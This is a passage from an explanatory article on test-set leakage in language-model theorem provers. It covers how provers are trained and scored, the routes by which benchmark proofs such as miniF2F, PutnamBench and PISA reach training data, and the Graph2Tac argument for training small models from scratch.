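# Test-set leakage in the pretraining data of language-model theorem provers

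## How language-model provers are trained and scored

A language-model theorem prover uses a large language model to write mathematical proofs in a formal language that another program can check. Researchers compare provers by counting how many theorems each one proves from a fixed public collection, called a benchmark. Test-set leakage occurs when benchmark theorems, or proofs of them, appear in the text used to train the language model. The model may then reproduce all or part of a proof from memory, and the score may overstate how well the prover does on theorems it has not seen.

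### Proof assistants

The checking program is part of a proof assistant, which is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. The main ones in this field are Lean, Coq (now called Rocq) and Isabelle. Here is a small Lean theorem, with its proof, stating that the sum of two even integers is even.

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
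  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n
  rw [hm, hn]
  ring
```

The first two lines are the statement. `a` and `b` are integers, `ha` and `hb` name the assumptions that each is even, and the claim follows the last colon. Everything after `by` is the proof, a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, Lean's running record of what remains to be proved and what can be used to prove it. The two `obtain` lines turn the assumptions into equations, a = m + m and b = n + n. The next line gives m + n as half of the sum, which leaves the equation a + b = (m + n) + (m + n) to prove. Then `rw` substitutes for a and b, and `ring` finishes the algebra.

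Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics for Lean, already contains this theorem as `Even.add`, so the single tactic `exact ha.add hb` also proves it. Lean accepts both proofs, but the shorter one requires only remembering that the library has the result.

*AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into Lean, explains that Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type, and that a small trusted program called the kernel checks that the term has that type. Tactics only help to build the term, and nobody has to trust them or the language model that chose them, because the kernel checks the finished term. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that this check guarantees only that this exact proof establishes this exact formal statement, given the stated axioms and library version.

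The formal statement can still be a bad translation of the mathematics. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as statements with counterexamples. They repaired 20 unprovable statements by hand, and two provers that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the repaired versions. Loopholes in the software can also let invalid proofs pass. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, compiles with a warning, so evaluators must reject any proof that contains it. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let through at least three bogus proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter checking tool. An accepted proof is about as certain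 as any result in mathematics if the statement is sound and the checker is up to date.

### How developers train provers

Most provers begin as general language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of web pages and code, called the pretraining corpus. Some developers then continue training the model on more mathematical data. Llemma, one of the models Jiang and colleagues survey, learned from a mixture of mathematical papers, web pages and code.

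Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of formal statements paired with proofs. Human-written formal proofs are scarce, so developers generate more. For the first DeepSeek-Prover, the developers used a model to translate competition problems into Lean (autoformalization), filtered the results, generated proofs and kept those that passed the checker. Developers can repeat the cycle by retraining the model on its own accepted proofs and then having it retry the theorems it failed to prove, a process called expert iteration.

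In reinforcement learning, the model attempts proofs and receives a reward that depends on whether the proof checker accepts them. In the small-scale experiments in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the model wrote four proofs for each statement, and Lean had at most 15 seconds to check each one. In addition to the reward for the whole proof, there were small penalties for individual tactics, −0.1 for an erroneous one and −0.05 for one that was only partially valid. Commercial developers now train on longer interactions. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a model that submits a proof, receives the compiler's error messages and revises until the proof compiles or the budget runs out.

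Some of the strongest recent systems skip the specialized training stages and connect a general commercial model to Lean through software tools. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) does this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. People who build such systems usually cannot see the model's training data, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a prover can at least inspect the proofs used in that last stage.

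### Two ways to produce a proof

In step-by-step search, the model takes the current proof state and generates several possible next tactics. Lean runs them, and each one that works leads to a new proof state. A search algorithm then selects which state to pursue. ReProver, from 2023, also retrieves lemmas from Mathlib that look useful for the current goal. HyperTree Proof Search, from 2022, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs also use.

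In whole-proof generation, the model reads the theorem and writes the complete proof in one pass. If Lean rejects the proof, the model can try again from scratch. A model that has seen the proof before can reproduce all of it this way, whereas in proof search it can recall one decisive lemma when it is needed and leave the rest to the search.

The distinction between the methods has become less clear since 2025. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which a general model edits a Lean file, receives errors and open goals after each edit, and searches Mathlib as needed. If the final check fails, the system summarizes what happened and the model continues from the same file. One successful attempt went through 1,123 of these rounds.

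### Pass rates and pass@k

A prover's pass rate is the share of test theorems for which it produces an accepted proof. Language models choose their output partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed, and researchers therefore report pass@k: a theorem counts as proved if at least one of k attempts passes the checker. Suppose that attempts are independent and that a model proves theorem i with probability pᵢ on any one of them. For a benchmark of N theorems, the expected score is

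pass@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

The score depends heavily on the number of attempts. A theorem that the model proves once in a thousand attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the chance of proving it at least once is 64% with 1,024 attempts and over 99.9% with 8,192. More attempts likewise raise the chance that a model produces a proof it recalls only occasionally.

Results on miniF2F, the oldest of the competition benchmarks described below, show how widely budgets vary. The figures come from Jiang and colleagues.

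| First public | System | Score on miniF2F test set | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Proof Artifact Co-training | 29.2% | 8 attempts, with search |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 64 attempts, with search |
| June 2023 | ReProver | 26.5% | 1 attempt, with search |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | repeated refinement, no fixed total |

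ReProver's lower score does not make it a worse prover than its predecessors, since it had a single attempt.

Even a single attempt can involve very different amounts of computation. Breen and colleagues report pass@1 for Ax-Prover because working researchers cannot afford thousands of attempts, but on their hardest benchmark one attempt could include 400 calls to the model. Moalla and colleagues point to two other systems whose single attempts allow 16 revisions of a proof plan and 50 rounds of work, and they recommend comparing provers by cost instead. Mistral AI's figures for Leanstral 1.5 support this recommendation. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 problems when each attempt was limited to 50,000 tokens (word fragments), and 587 on the same benchmark when the limit was 4 million.

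### The standard benchmarks

miniF2F, first released in 2021, has 488 formal statements, half for validation and half for testing. Most come from high-school contests, from the American AMC and AIME up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, it supplies a reference formal proof for some of its problems. Several repaired and translated versions are in circulation, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain that papers often fail to say which one they used.

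ProofNet (2023) contains 371 exercises from undergraduate mathematics, many from standard textbooks such as Rudin's on analysis. Each entry has a formal statement, plus an informal statement and proof (written in ordinary mathematical prose), but no formal proof.

The theorems in *PutnamBench* (2024) come from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. The first release had 640 theorems, all formalized in Lean and Isabelle and many also in Coq, and the Lean set has since grown to 672. *PutnamBench* omits proofs to minimize "potential test-set leakage", according to Tsoukalas (2024), who announced the benchmark on the Lean community's forum. However, the problems go back to 1962, and informal solutions to many of them were in print or online long before anyone formalized the problems.

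Three other benchmarks take their theorems from existing formal libraries. LeanDojo draws on Mathlib, CoqGym on a range of Coq projects, and PISA on Isabelle's standard library and its public archive of proofs. The makers set aside some theorems for testing and train on the rest. Every test theorem already has a formal proof in a public code repository, and that proof may be in a model's pretraining data however carefully the makers divided the theorems. In *miniCTX*, Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024) compared these three benchmarks with miniF2F and ProofNet and found that none of the five had a temporal split, a test set made only of theorems written after the model's training data ends.

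Provers now reach top scores on both competition benchmarks. Leanstral 1.5 scored 100% on both halves of miniF2F in July 2026, and Moalla and colleagues excluded miniF2F from their evaluation because current models solve nearly all of its problems.

In about two years, provers went from solving almost none of PutnamBench to solving all of it. When Tsoukalas announced the benchmark in July 2024, the methods tested had together solved one of its 640 Lean problems. On August 25, 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) solved all 672, at an average cost of about $74 per problem. It also corrected 28 faulty formal statements, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four more systems with perfect scores on the leaderboard by September. Of these, only Midas Prover was not given the answers to problems that ask for a value. *Humanize Olympiad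 Agents* (2026) reports that its h1 system, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also solved every problem, 670 in single runs and the last two with extra attempts.

### Leakage and the meaning of a score

Leakage, which many researchers call contamination, includes more than verbatim copies. The training data may contain a test theorem's formal proof, which the model can repeat. It may contain only an informal proof, which the model must still translate into working Lean code, often a substantial task. It may also contain a close equivalent, such as the same theorem under another name or in another proof assistant's language. PutnamBench withholds its formal proofs, which guards against models repeating them but does little about old competition solutions on the web.

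The checker cannot distinguish a leaked proof from a new one. Hu and colleagues write it as a function v(x, c, y), where x is the theorem, c is its context (the definitions and lemmas that come before it) and y is the proof. The function equals 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if not, and a pass rate is an average of these values. Because the function doesn't take the training data into account, a proof that the model copied from Mathlib and the same proof worked out from first principles both correctly get a 1, since both are valid.

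Formal checking therefore shows whether the proofs behind a pass rate are correct, and does so better than almost any other kind of AI evaluation can. It doesn't show whether the pass rate predicts success on theorems the model hasn't seen. Leaked theorems make the pass rate a poor predictor because they aren't representative of new ones. Suppose a prover recalls proofs of 44 of the 244 theorems in miniF2F's test set and can work out half of the remaining 200. It would score 59% and every proof would be valid, but its success rate on new theorems of similar difficulty would be about 50%.

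How much this matters depends on how the prover is used. An engineer who needs a routine lemma proved is not harmed if the model remembers the proof. A mathematician deciding whether to rely on a prover for unpublished work cares mostly about the second question, as does anyone comparing two provers whose models had different training data. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how far exposure to the benchmarks affected their own comparisons, because most frontier models are black boxes. Evidence has to come from outside the checker, such as from the contents of the training corpus, the dates on which theorems first appeared, or a prover's results on altered versions of familiar statements.

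## How benchmark theorems and their proofs reach training data

Benchmark theorems can enter a model's training data during pretraining, when developers gather text in bulk, or later, during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when developers choose the training problems. Most known routes are through pretraining, because the benchmarks and the libraries and competitions they draw on are public.

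### Formal libraries on GitHub

The libraries behind LeanDojo, CoqGym and PISA have been public for years, Mathlib since 2017. Hu and colleagues point out that virtually all modern language models train on public GitHub code. They conclude that the models have already been trained on these proofs, which partly invalidates results on such benchmarks. They infer the overlap from general practice, not from a search of any one corpus, but a training set that covered all of GitHub would almost certainly include Mathlib.

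The team that built Proof Artifact Co-training, a Lean prover from 2021, tested it on theorems from the Mathlib library and found Mathlib theorems in its pretraining corpus. Jason Rute, a member of the team, later described the leakage in *ProofGPT's performance on theorem proving* (Zhang, 2023), a thread on the Lean community's forum. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web, rather than from the mathematical papers, forum posts and GitHub code that the team had added. Mathlib theorems reached the corpus even though the GitHub portion held only Python files.

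Developers of Coq provers have mostly had to guess whether their test theorems were in a model's pretraining data. *Rango* (2024) describes a software-verification prover built by fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and tested on CoqStoq, a benchmark of theorems from GitHub projects. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what is in that model's pretraining data, so Rango's developers could say only that it might overlap with the benchmark. To partly address this, they also tested Rango on two projects that began after the model's training cutoff. *Graph2Tac* (2024), which presents another Coq prover, gives a "strong risk" of leakage as one reason for avoiding pretrained models altogether.

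In *Baldur* (2023), Emily First and colleagues describe an Isabelle prover built on Minerva, a language model that Google had trained on mathematical text. They tested it on 6,336 theorems from PISA, a dataset that includes Isabelle's public archive, the Archive of Formal Proofs, as it stood in October 2021. They write that Minerva's pretraining data did not include the PISA dataset itself but did include code, which may contain some of the same proofs. They ask readers to bear this possibility in mind but do not estimate the overlap. Baldur generates whole proofs, so it could have made full use of any that had leaked. Its best score was 47.9%, with 64 attempts per theorem.

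Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IsaMini*, fine-tuned two models and tested both on PISA. One was the base model for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. After private conversations with its developers, the researchers judged it likely that PISA was in the training data, because nobody had taken deliberate steps to exclude it. The other was Llemma, whose developers say they removed every proof whose name appears in PISA. Removal by name misses a theorem that a library's maintainers have since renamed.

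Xu and colleagues designed a new proof language, MiniLang, and tested whether models do better in it than in Isabelle's usual language. They argue that leakage does not threaten their main finding. The base models' training data contained no MiniLang, so memorized proofs would have favored the old language. This supports the comparison between the languages more than the absolute scores, which leakage could still inflate because a model that has memorized the idea of a proof may be able to express it in either language.

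### Forks, documentation and papers

Removing a library's main repository from a corpus leaves its copies behind. In the forum thread *Announcing Graph2Tac, a prover based on Tactician's new API* (Rute, 2024), Lasse Blaauwbroek, who worked on Graph2Tac with Rute, said he would expect developers to remove, at a minimum, exact copies of the test set, automatically generated documentation, papers written to accompany the code, and forks.

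A fork is a copy of a repository that another user keeps under a different address, so a filter that blocks only the original address misses it. Documentation tools turn source files into web pages, which a crawler collects as ordinary text. The Archive of Formal Proofs also offers its entries, including proofs, as typeset documents. Blaauwbroek listed precautions but gave no example of a model that had learned a test proof in one of these ways.

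Papers about provers can also contain benchmark solutions. *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (2023) introduced COPRA, a system that connects GPT-4 to Lean and Coq. The paper prints several complete Lean proofs that COPRA found for miniF2F problems, some next to the proofs from the benchmark's repository. COPRA also proved 19 test problems that had no proof in the repository. Now that provers have solved every problem in miniF2F and PutnamBench, their developers can publish complete sets of solutions, which may end up in the training data of later models.

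### Solutions published with the benchmark

Some benchmarks are published with solutions. ProofNet includes informal proofs, and the original miniF2F repository contains full Lean solutions to some of its 244 test problems. Hu and colleagues counted 72 of these solutions, while COPRA's developers counted 80 and sorted them by complexity.

| Proof in the miniF2F repository | Test problems | Proved by COPRA |
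|---|---|---|
| A single tactic without arguments | 25 | 25 |
| Two tactics | 16 | 14 |
| More than two tactics, or one with several arguments | 39 | 17 |
| None, only the placeholder `sorry` | 164 | 19 |

The figures of 72 and 80 may differ only because the two teams looked at different versions of the repository. The 25 single-tactic proofs hardly matter as leaks. Each is one standard command, such as `norm_num`, which simplifies numerical expressions, and a prover would try it early on even if it had never seen the problem. But memorizing one of the 39 more complex proofs could save a prover substantial work.

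COPRA proved 70% of the problems with a published proof and 12% of those without one. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because people tend to formalize easy problems first, so the problems with published proofs are also easier on average. The share of proved theorems that had no published proof was similar for COPRA (25%) and ReProver, a much smaller model (about 23%). Comparisons of scores on exposed and unexposed problems have to allow for the difference in difficulty.

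COPRA's developers also doubt that GPT-4 could have made much use of the published solutions. COPRA proves theorems step by step, and after the first step it gives GPT-4 only the current goal, not the original theorem. Source files on GitHub list a proof's tactics but not the proof states between them, so GPT-4 would have had to connect an unfamiliar intermediate goal with a proof it had seen only as a list of tactics. This argument is reasonable for a general model inside a step-by-step prover. It doesn't apply to provers that write whole proofs, and it is weaker for models trained on specialized mathematical corpora, some of which include proof states.

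### Formalizations that come later

A formal proof of a benchmark problem may become public after the benchmark's release. Hu and colleagues found full solutions to 12 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems that miniF2F's own repository had left unsolved. The solutions were in Mathlib's archive of formalized Olympiad problems and in Compfiles, a separate catalog of competition problems with Lean proofs. Together with the first 72, they bring the total with full solutions on GitHub to at least 84 of the 244 test problems, or 34%. Hu and colleagues counted 19 IMO problems in the test set, so seven had no known public solution at the time.

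Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov (2024) filled that gap in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*. They count 20 IMO problems in the test set, not 19, and found public formal proofs for only six. They wrote and published Lean 4 proofs for the other 14. Their count of six is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' 12, though the teams may have searched at different times, looked in different places, or used different standards for what counts as the same problem. Whatever the reason, every IMO problem in the test set now has a public Lean proof, which on Hu and colleagues' figures raises the minimum number of exposed problems from 84 to 91.

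Yousefzadeh and colleagues had a good reason to publish proofs, since researchers can't easily see where a prover went wrong on a problem that has no reference proof. For the same reason, the team also broke the proofs of 13 IMO problems, ten of them from miniF2F, into 1,329 smaller lemmas for testing models. The proof of one problem from 1985 runs to 1,310 lines and yielded 427 lemmas. The team advises against fine-tuning on the complete proofs and recommends keeping training sets clearly separate from miniF2F's test set. Developers can follow that advice when they choose their own fine-tuning data, but web crawlers that collect pretraining data will still pick up the files.

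More releases like this one are likely, because proof-assistant users want to formalize competition problems. Hu and colleagues suggest that this may be an inherent problem for small competition benchmarks. The IMO sets only six new problems a year, and formalizers tend to avoid some kinds, such as geometry, because they are hard to express in Lean. Benchmark makers and volunteers therefore formalize many of the same problems.

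Anyone who wants a prover to do well in future competitions also has a practical reason to formalize problems from past ones, as Rute noted in another forum thread, *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs* (Rute, 2024). He saw a growing overlap between miniF2F and the problems the community had formalized, and expected the same to happen with PutnamBench. He suggested that benchmarks should avoid anything the community wants to formalize.

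Alex Meiburg replied that this conflicts with two of Rute's other requests. Rute wanted benchmarks to contain problems that theorem-proving researchers care about, and he had warned that any problem that isn't novel will have an informal proof online. Meiburg had trouble picturing a new problem that experts care about but nobody would want to formalize. One idea was to use problems with large constants, such as a calculation in an unusually high dimension. But if a general method exists, a model could memorize it and plug in the numbers.

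### Ports from Lean 3 to Lean 4

Lean 4 does not run files written for Lean 3, so the community had to translate Mathlib and the existing benchmarks. The 72 solutions in miniF2F's repository are in Lean 3. Hu and colleagues still count them as exposed, because they translate directly into Lean 4. The theorem about even integers from the previous section shows how little may change. In Lean 3 it looks like this:

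```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : even a) (hb : even b) :
  even (a + b) :=
begin
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha,
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb,
  use m + n,
  rw [hm, hn],
  ring,
end
```

The five tactics are the same as in Lean 4 and in the same order. Only the punctuation, the words `begin` and `end`, and the capital letter in `Even` differ. Longer proofs often need more changes because many library lemmas have new names, but the plan of the proof stays the same. A search of the training data for the exact Lean 4 text would miss the Lean 3 version.

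ProofNet also exists in both Lean 3 and Lean 4. It has no formal proofs to leak, but a model can still learn its statements, and seeing an exercise in both languages gives the model more exposure to it. By November 2024, Rute thought it was too late to hope that developers had not trained on both versions. Auguste Poiroux, who had been correcting the Lean 4 version, agreed that every additional version raises the chance of contamination. He pointed out that most closed models at the time had training cutoffs before 2024, which made the Lean 4 version more or less safe to use with them, but he expected this to last only a few more months.

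### Informal solutions to competition problems

The most widely available proof of a competition problem is usually written in ordinary prose. Rute argued that unless a problem is new, its proof is online in English, Chinese or another language and will be part of the training data. The prover's task is then to autoformalize a known proof.

People who think only about code can overlook this route. In Zhang's thread, Zhangir Azerbayev, one of ProofNet's creators, first said he could think of no obvious way for miniF2F to have entered the training data of ProofGPT, an open model for mathematics. Rute replied that the data quite possibly included ordinary-language versions of many miniF2F problems, because they are standard competition problems. Azerbayev agreed that those versions were likely in the Pile, the public text collection used for the model's general pretraining, but said the formal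 versions almost certainly were not. He called this another example of decontamination being "an ill posed problem", since there is no single text to find and remove.

The design of some provers could let them draw directly on such memories. When its ordinary search fails, COPRA can ask GPT-4 to write an informal proof, which guides the search for a formal one. COPRA's developers acknowledge that a language model has likely seen correct informal proofs of miniF2F problems, and that using informal proofs moves the task toward autoformalization. This concern hardly arises in software verification, where a theorem about a particular program often has no informal proof. Researchers disagree about whether a known informal proof should count as leakage, but having seen one in training is probably the most common form of exposure for competition benchmarks.

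### Exposure during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A prover may go through several rounds of training by different organizations, and removing test theorems from one round does not remove them from the others. Poiroux, for example, suggested Llemma as a safer choice for work on ProofNet because its developers had filtered ProofNet out of their mathematical corpus. Rute objected that this filter covered only the last round. Llemma's developers had started from Code Llama, which Meta had built from Llama 2, and outsiders did not know everything in Meta's data. Poiroux thought the base models' pretraining data ended in September 2022, before ProofNet came out, but conceded that Meta might have accidentally included ProofNet in later fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues removed PISA's test proofs from their fine-tuning set of about 332,000 proofs, but could not filter the base model's training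 data.

Near copies of test proofs can enter fine-tuning data even when the test theorems themselves stay out. PISA splits its theorems at random, with 95% for training, 1% for validation and 4% for testing. The theorems next to a test theorem in the same file are therefore mostly training data, and First and colleagues note that their proofs may be similar or even identical to the test theorem's proof. CoqGym instead keeps all of a project's theorems on the same side of the split. First and colleagues defend both designs, arguing that a random split suits a tool for extending an existing project, where users want it to adapt neighboring proofs, while a split by project is a better guide to performance on a new project.

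Another of their experiments suggests how useful neighboring proofs can be. Adding the preceding lines of the file to the model's input raised its score with 64 attempts from 40.7% to 47.5%. They then looked at five theorems that the model had proved only with this extra text, and in three cases it had copied and adapted a nearby proof. The sample is small, and the model took these proofs from its input at test time, not from its training. But a model that had learned the same proofs in fine-tuning could adapt them in a similar way.

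In reinforcement learning and expert iteration, a test statement can contaminate training even if its proof never leaks. If the statement enters the pool of practice problems and one of the model's attempts succeeds, further training reinforces the proof it found, and the model may remember that proof by the time of the test. Withholding formal proofs, as PutnamBench does, cannot prevent this.

Developers could add benchmark theorems to their training data without copying a benchmark. Many collect old competition problems from the web and translate them into Lean, and some of those problems may also be in miniF2F or PutnamBench. A search for exact matches will miss a translation that uses a different theorem name, different variables or a rearranged formula.

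In a forum post, Rute voiced a suspicion that two developers had trained too close to the test. He wrote that Harmonic, an AI company that had reported a score of 90% on miniF2F, had changed the problems and trained specifically on ones very similar to those in the test. He also wrote that DeepSeek "probably is doing RL [reinforcement learning] on the test problems without realizing it". He offered no evidence for either opinion in the post, and added that such practices aren't necessarily wrong and that the results were still interesting.

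Changing the problems can be legitimate, since some of miniF2F's formal statements were faulty. Rute himself estimated that 10–20% of the entries in benchmarks without proofs contain mistakes that make them trivially true or false. DeepSeek's first prover learned from translated competition problems, so an accidental overlap with miniF2F is plausible, but that isn't evidence that it happened. Finding out would require comparing the test problems with the statements each company used to train its prover, and checking for the same mathematics as well as the same text.

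## The case for training small models from scratch

A developer who trains a prover only on a known set of formal proofs can search that set for the test theorems. Outsiders can rarely do this with a web-scale corpus. Many developers keep their corpus secret, and Yousefzadeh and colleagues note that even a known corpus is so large that it is hard to compare with a test set. A from-scratch model starts with random weights and learns nothing from the general web, so it cannot recall a proof that its developers left out of the training set.

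Lasse Blaauwbroek and Jason Rute argued for this approach in January 2024, when they and four colleagues released their Coq prover, Graph2Tac. They gave their reasons in the *Graph2Tac* paper and in Rute's forum thread announcing it.

### Why Blaauwbroek and Rute left pretrained models out

The team compared its prover with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. Kaiyu Yang, one of LeanDojo's creators, asked in the thread why they had trained this transformer from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing model such as Mistral 7B. Rute replied that the main reason was leakage, since the test theorems had been online for a while and could easily be in the pretraining data. He thought researchers still understood this problem very poorly. A lesser concern was making a fair comparison with the team's own network, which had learned only from Coq.

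Yang suggested testing pretrained models anyway and warning readers about possible contamination. Blaauwbroek thought a warning would not be enough. He considered it a researcher's job to interpret results, and was fairly confident that other researchers, the press and the public would misread a comparison between pretrained models and models trained from scratch. Caveats are easily lost, for instance when someone copies a pass rate into another paper's table without the caveat.

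Blaauwbroek also objected that nobody would know what a higher score meant. Pretraining might help because a large and varied corpus makes a model more capable in general, or because the corpus contains material similar to the test. Suppose a transformer proves 15% of the test theorems when trained from scratch and 30% after pretraining. A reader cannot tell from the two scores how much of the gain comes from skill and how much from recall. If recall accounts for most of it, the pretrained model is mainly translating recalled material into the right format, while the from-scratch model has to find the proof. Blaauwbroek found translation interesting but considered it a very different task. He thought it inappropriate to mix the two without an analysis that he described as very difficult and possibly impossible.

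This argument holds as long as nobody can rule out that a model has memorized a test proof, even without evidence that any model has. Researchers usually can't rule out memorization in closed models.

Rute agreed that researchers needed to separate the two explanations, and suspected that the answer depended on the system. He could imagine leakage being a huge factor for a prover that calls GPT-4 directly, and the general benefits of pretraining mattering more when developers retrain a pretrained model on proofs. He also worried that excluding pretraining would give up something valuable. Blaauwbroek said he did not want to block research on language models and wanted the field to agree on rules for such comparisons.

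### The Graph2Tac experiment

The team took its data from 120 Coq packages, which are separately published libraries on subjects as different as analysis and compilers. Together they contain about 520,000 definitions, 266,000 of which are theorems, and 4.6 million proof steps. The team sorted the packages so that each came after the ones it depends on, then cut the list to leave about 91% of the theorems for training. A test package could therefore build on training packages, but its own theorems were new to the models. (An appendix to *Graph2Tac* gives the dependency the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the paper also reports results for test theorems that rely only on definitions from the training data.)

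The team drew 2,000 theorems at random from the test packages and gave each solver 10 minutes per theorem on one CPU.

- The **nearest-neighbor solver** contains no neural network. It keeps a database of proof states and the tactic that someone used in each. Given a new proof state, it looks up the most similar ones and tries their tactics unchanged. The offline version searches only proofs from the training packages. The online version searches the 1,000 most recent proof steps, including those earlier in the same file.
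- **Graph2Tac** is a graph neural network. It reads each definition or proof state as a graph with links to the definitions it mentions, and during training it learns a list of 128 numbers to represent each definition. When it meets a new definition, it computes a representation from the definition's graph and the representations of the concepts inside it. In a version built for comparison, new definitions get random numbers instead.
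- The **transformer** is a 12-layer model in the style of GPT-2, trained only on Coq proofs. It reads the proof state as text and writes the next tactic as text.
- **CoqHammer** translates the goal into a simpler logic, passes it to conventional automated provers and rebuilds their proofs in Coq.

| Solver | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Coq's built-in automation | 7.5% |
| Transformer | 10.5% |
| Transformer with its own GPU | 14.8% |
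| Nearest neighbor, offline | 15.0% |
| CoqHammer | 17.4% |
| Graph network, random numbers for new definitions | 17.4% |
| Nearest neighbor, online | 25.8% |
| Graph2Tac | 26.1% |
| Graph2Tac and online nearest neighbor combined | 33.2% |

Information from the new package made the largest difference. Access to recent proofs multiplied the nearest-neighbor solver's score by 1.7, and representations of new definitions multiplied the graph network's by 1.5. The two solvers also tended to prove different theorems. The combined figure counts a theorem as proved if either solver proved it within five minutes, which simulates running both on the same CPU.

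The solvers differed less on theorems that relied on no new definitions, and the best proved over 60% of these. On theorems that depended on ten or more, the online solvers did much better than the others.

The transformer lost partly because it is slow. The graph network with random numbers for new definitions proved about as many theorems as the transformer when they were compared by model calls instead of minutes. The online nearest-neighbor solver, a simple method, also did better than the earlier literature would suggest. In an informal comparison on six CoqGym projects, it proved 28.4% of the theorems, while Proverbot9001, an older neural prover, proved 19.4%, although project versions and time limits differed. None of the earlier systems in that comparison had web-scale pretraining, so leakage was unlikely to have distorted the results.

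The percentages in the table exclude two test packages. One replaces Coq's standard library, which CoqHammer needs. The other, `tlc`, contains an axiom, `skip_axiom`, that asserts a falsehood as a shortcut for use during development. Any statement can be proved from this axiom, and Graph2Tac used it to prove 192 of the 500 theorems sampled from the package. The developers acknowledge that excluding these packages heavily influences the results, and that a different split would probably give different pass rates. They also trained only one copy of each model, so small differences in the table mean little.

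### Why earlier proofs in the same package are fair to use

The online nearest-neighbor solver copies tactics from proofs by the same author, sometimes from a few lines above the test theorem. This differs from the copying that from-scratch training is supposed to prevent, because those earlier proofs would have been available when someone first proved the theorem.

Suppose a package contains theorems t₁, …, tₙ in order, with proofs π₁, …, πₙ. A person about to prove tₙ has its statement and everything before it, including π₁ to πₙ₋₁. The proof πₙ does not exist yet, and neither do later files that might use tₙ or repeat its argument. The online solver has the same information as that person. A model pretrained on the finished package may also have learned πₙ and everything after it, which no user with a new theorem could provide.

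In one test file, three consecutive facts have the same one-line proof, `by case: ctiW`. The online nearest-neighbor solver proved the third by reusing this line, but neither Graph2Tac nor any offline solver proved it. Someone working on the file would probably have reused the line too, so this success is a fair measure of the tool's usefulness.

The 25.8% is a reasonable guide to how much the solver helps in the middle of a project, but it is less informative about unfamiliar subjects and probably too high for the first file of a new project. When the team varied which proofs the solver could search, they found that much of its power came from copying tactics already in the current file, and they called the approach slightly brittle for that reason.

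An experiment in *Rango* measures how much a model can gain from training on a project without having seen the test proof. The developers of Rango, the software-verification prover built on DeepSeek-Coder, first trained it with all the test projects held out. They then trained it again with only individual files held out, so the training set included other files from the same projects. They tested both versions on 500 theorems.

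| Version of Rango | Whole project held out | Only some files held out |
|---|---|---|
| Can look up the project's earlier proofs and lemmas | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| Cannot look them up | 17.8% | 25.4% |

Training on neighboring files raised the number of proofs by 43% when the model could not look up earlier proofs, and by 15% when it could. Looking up proofs at test time thus gives the model much of what it would otherwise have to learn in training, while using only proofs that come before the theorem. These figures also suggest that a pretraining corpus containing a test project can raise a model's score substantially, even with every test proof removed.

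### What from-scratch training costs

The most obvious drawback of training from scratch is limited data. Graph2Tac's dataset of 266,000 theorems is one of the largest of its kind, but roughly half of its definitions are variants that Coq derives automatically from others. The dataset contains no textbooks, papers or forum discussions, so a model trained on it alone has to learn what mathematicians know about groups or polynomials from formal proofs.

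With so little data, developers tend to train small models, which may be poor stand-ins for large ones. *Graph2Tac* acknowledges that its transformer only approximates those in earlier work, which were larger, were pretrained and had more computing power, and that some abilities may emerge only at larger scale. The dataset also breaks complex tactics into simpler ones, so a proof may take more steps, which especially hurts a slow model. The experiment therefore shows that a graph network can beat a small transformer trained on the same proofs, but not that graph networks beat language models in general. Rute conceded that it was fair to ask how much pretraining would have helped.

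Small models also have practical benefits. The Graph2Tac team wanted a prover that ordinary Coq users could run, and their model works on a typical computer without a GPU. Training took 20 days on two A100 GPUs, but a version saved after two days did just as well, proving 26.7% of the test theorems. A university group could afford to repeat the experiment. The team also released the code, data, trained models and raw results, so other researchers can check whether a test theorem was in the training set.

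From-scratch training doesn't prevent leakage if developers are careless about the training set. Coq users copy theorems from one project to another, so theorems in a held-out package may also appear in the training data. To address this, Rango's developers removed from their fine-tuning data any file containing a theorem with exactly the same statement as one in the test set, but they could not do the same for DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining data.

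### Later comparisons with pretrained provers

*Rango* contains the most direct comparison between a pretrained Coq prover and solvers without pretraining. The paper compares Rango, a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, with Proverbot9001 and Tactician, whose nearest-neighbor solver is closely related to the online one in the Graph2Tac experiment. The tests cover the 12 projects in the paper's own CoqStoq benchmark and the two projects that began after DeepSeek-Coder's training cutoff.

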